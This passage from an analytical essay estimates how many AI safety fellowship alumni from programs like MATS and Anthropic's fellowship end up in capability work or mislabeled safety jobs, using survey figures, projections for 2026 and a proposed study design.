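With numbers this small, one person's answer changes the result a lot. Even if the 72 were a random sample, one person in 72 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7.5%. The sample wasn't random, because alumni chose whether to reply, and about 85 didn't. The share among all alumni would be 0.6% if none of those 85 did capability work and 55% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but if one in ten did, the share would be about 6%.

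The survey also relied on people to classify their own work. Ryan Kidd, who codirects MATS, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that "all safety work is capabilities work", so even experts may not agree on how to classify it. Someone like Dana, who believed the title "AI safety engineer", would probably have chosen alignment. A survey like this can find people who know they left safety work, but it will miss those who haven't noticed that their jobs are mislabeled.

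### Newer figures from MATS

In the same January 2026 interview, Kidd said that 80% of the 446 people who had gone through MATS got permanent jobs in AI safety, but he added that some of them are independent researchers living on grants. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* also gives about 80% for alumni in general, but another MATS announcement gives 80% only for those who finished before 2025. It isn't clear which group MATS measured, and MATS hasn't published what the other fifth do.

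The timing of a count also matters. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of one small group were working full-time on AI safety within five months of leaving. Another 22% were doing some safety-related work, 6% were learning skills in industry outside AI safety, and 17% had not found a job. A count that treated everyone outside full-time safety work as lost to the field would have included people who were still looking for a job.

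MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes 106 of them, but its employer figures don't make sense. In one cohort of 18, the table lists everyone as working at a frontier company and 94% as working at an AI safety organization. Overlapping categories could explain that, but not why the written summary puts the share at safety organizations at 50 to 80% or more when the lowest figure in the table is 83%. The analysis also has no category for capability work, so it would count a pretraining engineer and an alignment researcher at Anthropic the same way. Until someone corrects or explains the table, the 2025 survey adds little to the 2024 one.

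### Fellows whom Anthropic hired

Anthropic hires a much larger share of its own fellows. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of an older program description, states that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company full-time. Anthropic now reports that over 35% of past fellows joined "to work full-time on AI safety". The program has had 200 or more participants, but some haven't finished, so the company has probably hired several dozen.

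The newer wording is clearer on a point that the older wording left open, but it relies on Anthropic's own definitions. Anthropic doesn't list the teams these people joined or how many were still doing safety work a year later. Its fellowship covers subjects including human supervision of AI systems, security and model welfare (whether AI systems themselves could be harmed). Someone who started on one of these subjects and moved to pretraining after eight months could still be counted in the 35%.

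The fellowship would also have a high hiring rate if it worked as a long job interview for real safety positions. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, people who work with Anthropic mentors at MATS often end up doing safety research at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

Many fellows want these jobs before they get an offer. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort which employers interested them, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most people in the spring 2024 extension group also hoped to join a frontier company, though MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to and succeeded. Someone who has wanted to work at Anthropic for years might have taken a job there even if it had been labeled accurately.

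### Concentration at Anthropic

Some people in the field worry more about how many of its best researchers work at one organization. In April 2026 Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, judged that Anthropic employed a clear majority of the field's "skill-weighted" talent. He thought that in 2024 it had more than any other organization but less than half.

In a skill-weighted estimate, a very good researcher counts for more than an average one, and the result depends heavily on how much more. Suppose 200 people in a field of 1,400 work at Anthropic. If each counts as much as ten people elsewhere, Anthropic has 63% of the field's talent (2,000 units out of 3,200). If each counts as much as five, it has 45%. Chan gave no weights or head count and wrote the post very quickly, so his figure is an informed impression.

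Chan didn't think the field's concentration at Anthropic was clearly bad. If the best plan is for a careful company to stay ahead and use its lead to make AI safer, then much of the field would have to work there. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, fools itself because it wants profit, or can't make good use of one more researcher, the whole field suffers. Chan also said that the AI safety community didn't really exist outside Anthropic. One reader objected that there are plenty of other organizations.

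In a separate exchange in 2026, Beth Barnes, who runs METR, wrote that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another participant named 14 people at METR who had been around the field for years, including Barnes and Chan. Barnes replied that many of them had been students, part-time contractors or grantmakers, or had worked on policy. For contrast, she listed 30 people at Anthropic with several years of experience in technical safety. She expected to be wrong about two or so of them, and thought there were probably about 30 more whose cases were less clear.

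Habryka, who also took part, agreed that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI. But he considered technical safety research one of the less valuable uses of an additional person, and thought the loss of organizers, founders and writers mattered more. By that standard, Barnes's list of 30 researchers overstates the field's loss to Anthropic, and she underestimated its loss to METR.

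None of this shows that anybody was diverted. Barnes's list includes Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who helped found Anthropic, so no job title misled them about what the company does. It also includes Jan Leike, who presumably asked Anthropic hard questions before joining, after his experience at OpenAI. A field with 60% of its people at one company, all doing the work they signed up for, would have lost fewer people to mislabeling than a field with only 5% at companies, all of whom came because of a false label.

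The field can also lose people's time to accurately labeled work that doesn't succeed, as may have happened at METR. Habryka thought many people had joined METR to work on companies' promises to pause or add protections if their models became dangerous, and that this approach hadn't worked out.

Still, if most experienced researchers work at one company, nonprofits have fewer people who could replace a senior colleague or supervise a newcomer. Losing one of those few to mislabeled work then does more damage than it would have in 2020.

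### A rough range for 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026. If 4.5% of them go to frontier companies outside the safety teams, as Clay estimated for earlier fellows, that would be 90 to 113 people.

| Basis for the rate | Rate | People, out of 2,000–2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, capability work only | 1.4% | 28–35 |
| The same survey with the late replies | 4.1% | 81–101 |
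| Clay's estimate | 4.5% | 90–113 |
| Clay's estimate, if none came from the policy and journalism programs | 6.9% | 138–173 |
| Clay's estimate, if he found half the alumni and the rest had three times the rate | 9% | 180–225 |

These rows depend on the 2026 fellows having careers like those of earlier fellows. They may not, because there are many more of them and the companies are growing quickly. Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, which could draw more fellows into safety teams, while most of the companies' other openings are now far from research.

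The rows also count a person once for each fellowship they do. In Clay's data, 11% of people did another fellowship afterward, so the 2,000 to 2,500 places may go to somewhat fewer people.

So far, the count assumes that everyone on a company's safety team does safety work. To relax this, let N be the number of fellows, s the share who join company safety teams, and m the share of those whose work is mislabeled. The number in other work at frontier companies is then

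N × (0.045 + s × m)

Nobody has published the share of fellows in general who work on company safety teams, but Clay's figures put an upper limit on it. If 80% of alumni work in AI safety and most of those are at nonprofits, fewer than 40% of alumni can be on company safety teams. The real share is probably well below that, because the 40% also has to include people in governments and universities.

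There is no good estimate of m. The figure of one in six comes from a defender of Anthropic's fellowship, who said that share of off-topic projects wouldn't bother him. He wasn't reporting the actual share. The figure of one in two is a pessimistic guess.

| Share who join company safety teams (s) | None mislabeled | One in six mislabeled | Half mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90–113 | 123–154 | 190–238 |
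| 20% | 90–113 | 157–196 | 290–363 |
| 40% (upper limit) | 90–113 | 223–279 | 490–613 |

The total therefore depends much more on the company safety teams than on the 4.5%. If a fifth of fellows join those teams and half the work there is mislabeled, the teams account for about two-thirds of the people in other work.

The two parts of the formula also describe different problems. Clay's 4.5% are people outside the safety teams, and most of them presumably have titles that don't mention safety. A former fellow on a pretraining team knows that she is helping to build a more capable model. The fellowship's name or the company's reputation might have misled her, but her job title didn't. Only the second part, s × m, counts people in jobs with a false safety label. If s is 20% and m is one in six, that is 67 to 83 people.

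Some of those people would have taken the same job under an accurate title because of the pay, the city or the colleagues, so the label didn't divert them. If the label changed the decision for one in four, it diverted 17 to 21 of the year's fellows. Estimating the resulting loss would require applying the loss formula to each of them, and the answer will often be small for junior people with good substitutes.

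*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the whole field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical work. Twenty diverted people would be just under 2% of that total. The 613 in the table's worst case would be more than half, but that number includes people who weren't diverted by a label, and the comparison is between one year's beginners and a field that contains many experienced people. I wouldn't give much weight to either estimate. The gap between them comes almost entirely from s, m and the one-in-four guess, for which there are no data.

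### What the counts leave out

None of these sources reports why people moved. A former fellow may have joined a pretraining team because she stopped believing in the risk or never cared much about it, because she needed a visa, or because safety organizations turned her down. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS asked mentors to rate how committed their fellows were to reducing the risk, on a scale of ten. The median was 8, but 15% scored below 6, and a 5 meant the person might switch to something else if safety work became too inconvenient. Fellows with low scores were also more likely to have worked with a mentor at a frontier company. If one of them now does capability work, the field may have lost a researcher for reasons unrelated to mislabeling.

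The only evidence of what fellows would have done otherwise is scattered remarks. When MATS asked in its 2024 survey whether the program had harmed their careers, one person answered that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without it. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old machine learning job. If someone like the second person later joins a product team, they have roughly returned to the career they would have had anyway. But these answers are about the effect of the fellowship. To measure diversion, someone would have to ask people which job they would have chosen if the one they took hadn't been labeled AI safety.

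Nonresponse is a problem for every survey, and probably a worse one here. Alumni who still work in the field have more reasons to stay in touch with their fellowship, such as references and future collaborators, than alumni who feel misled or a little guilty.

### How a study could find out

A better study would begin before people took their jobs. Several fellowships could ask everyone who accepts a place why they want it, which other offers they have, and what they expect to do next. When fellows later accept a job, the researchers would ask what they think it involves and what they would have done otherwise. Answers given at the time are more reliable than memories from two years later, when people have had time to justify their choices to themselves.

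The researchers would follow up after one and two years and ask each person how they had spent the past month. To check whether a job was mislabeled, they could remove the title and employer from the description and have several experts classify the work. The experts should include people who disagree about what counts as safety. For people who stopped replying, the researchers could get basic facts from public profiles and interview a random sample by phone.

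If the true share in some kind of work is 4.5%, a study would need about 1,650 people, most of a year's fellows, to measure it to within one percentage point. No single program has that many, so the fellowships would have to cooperate. An outside group should run the study, because alumni may not want to tell MATS or Anthropic that a program misled them.

An experiment could test the effect of labels more cheaply. Researchers could show job seekers two openings, one at a nonprofit and one at a company. Everyone would see the same duties and pay, but half would see the company job titled "AI safety engineer" and half would see it titled "product reliability engineer". If 50% chose the company job under the first title and 40% under the second, the label would have changed the choice of about one person in ten. Detecting a difference of that size takes just under 400 people in each group. The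 effect might be smaller in real job searches, where people have more at stake and can ask questions, but the experiment would replace the guess of one in four with a measurement.

MATS's own admissions records could also help researchers estimate how much the fellowship itself changes where people end up working. In 2026 its mentors ranked the finalists, offered places to those at the top, and put others on a waiting list. The last person to get an offer and the first who missed out are probably much alike. Comparing the later careers of many such pairs could show, for instance, whether the fellowship leads people to join frontier companies when they otherwise wouldn't have, or mostly helps people who were already on their way there.
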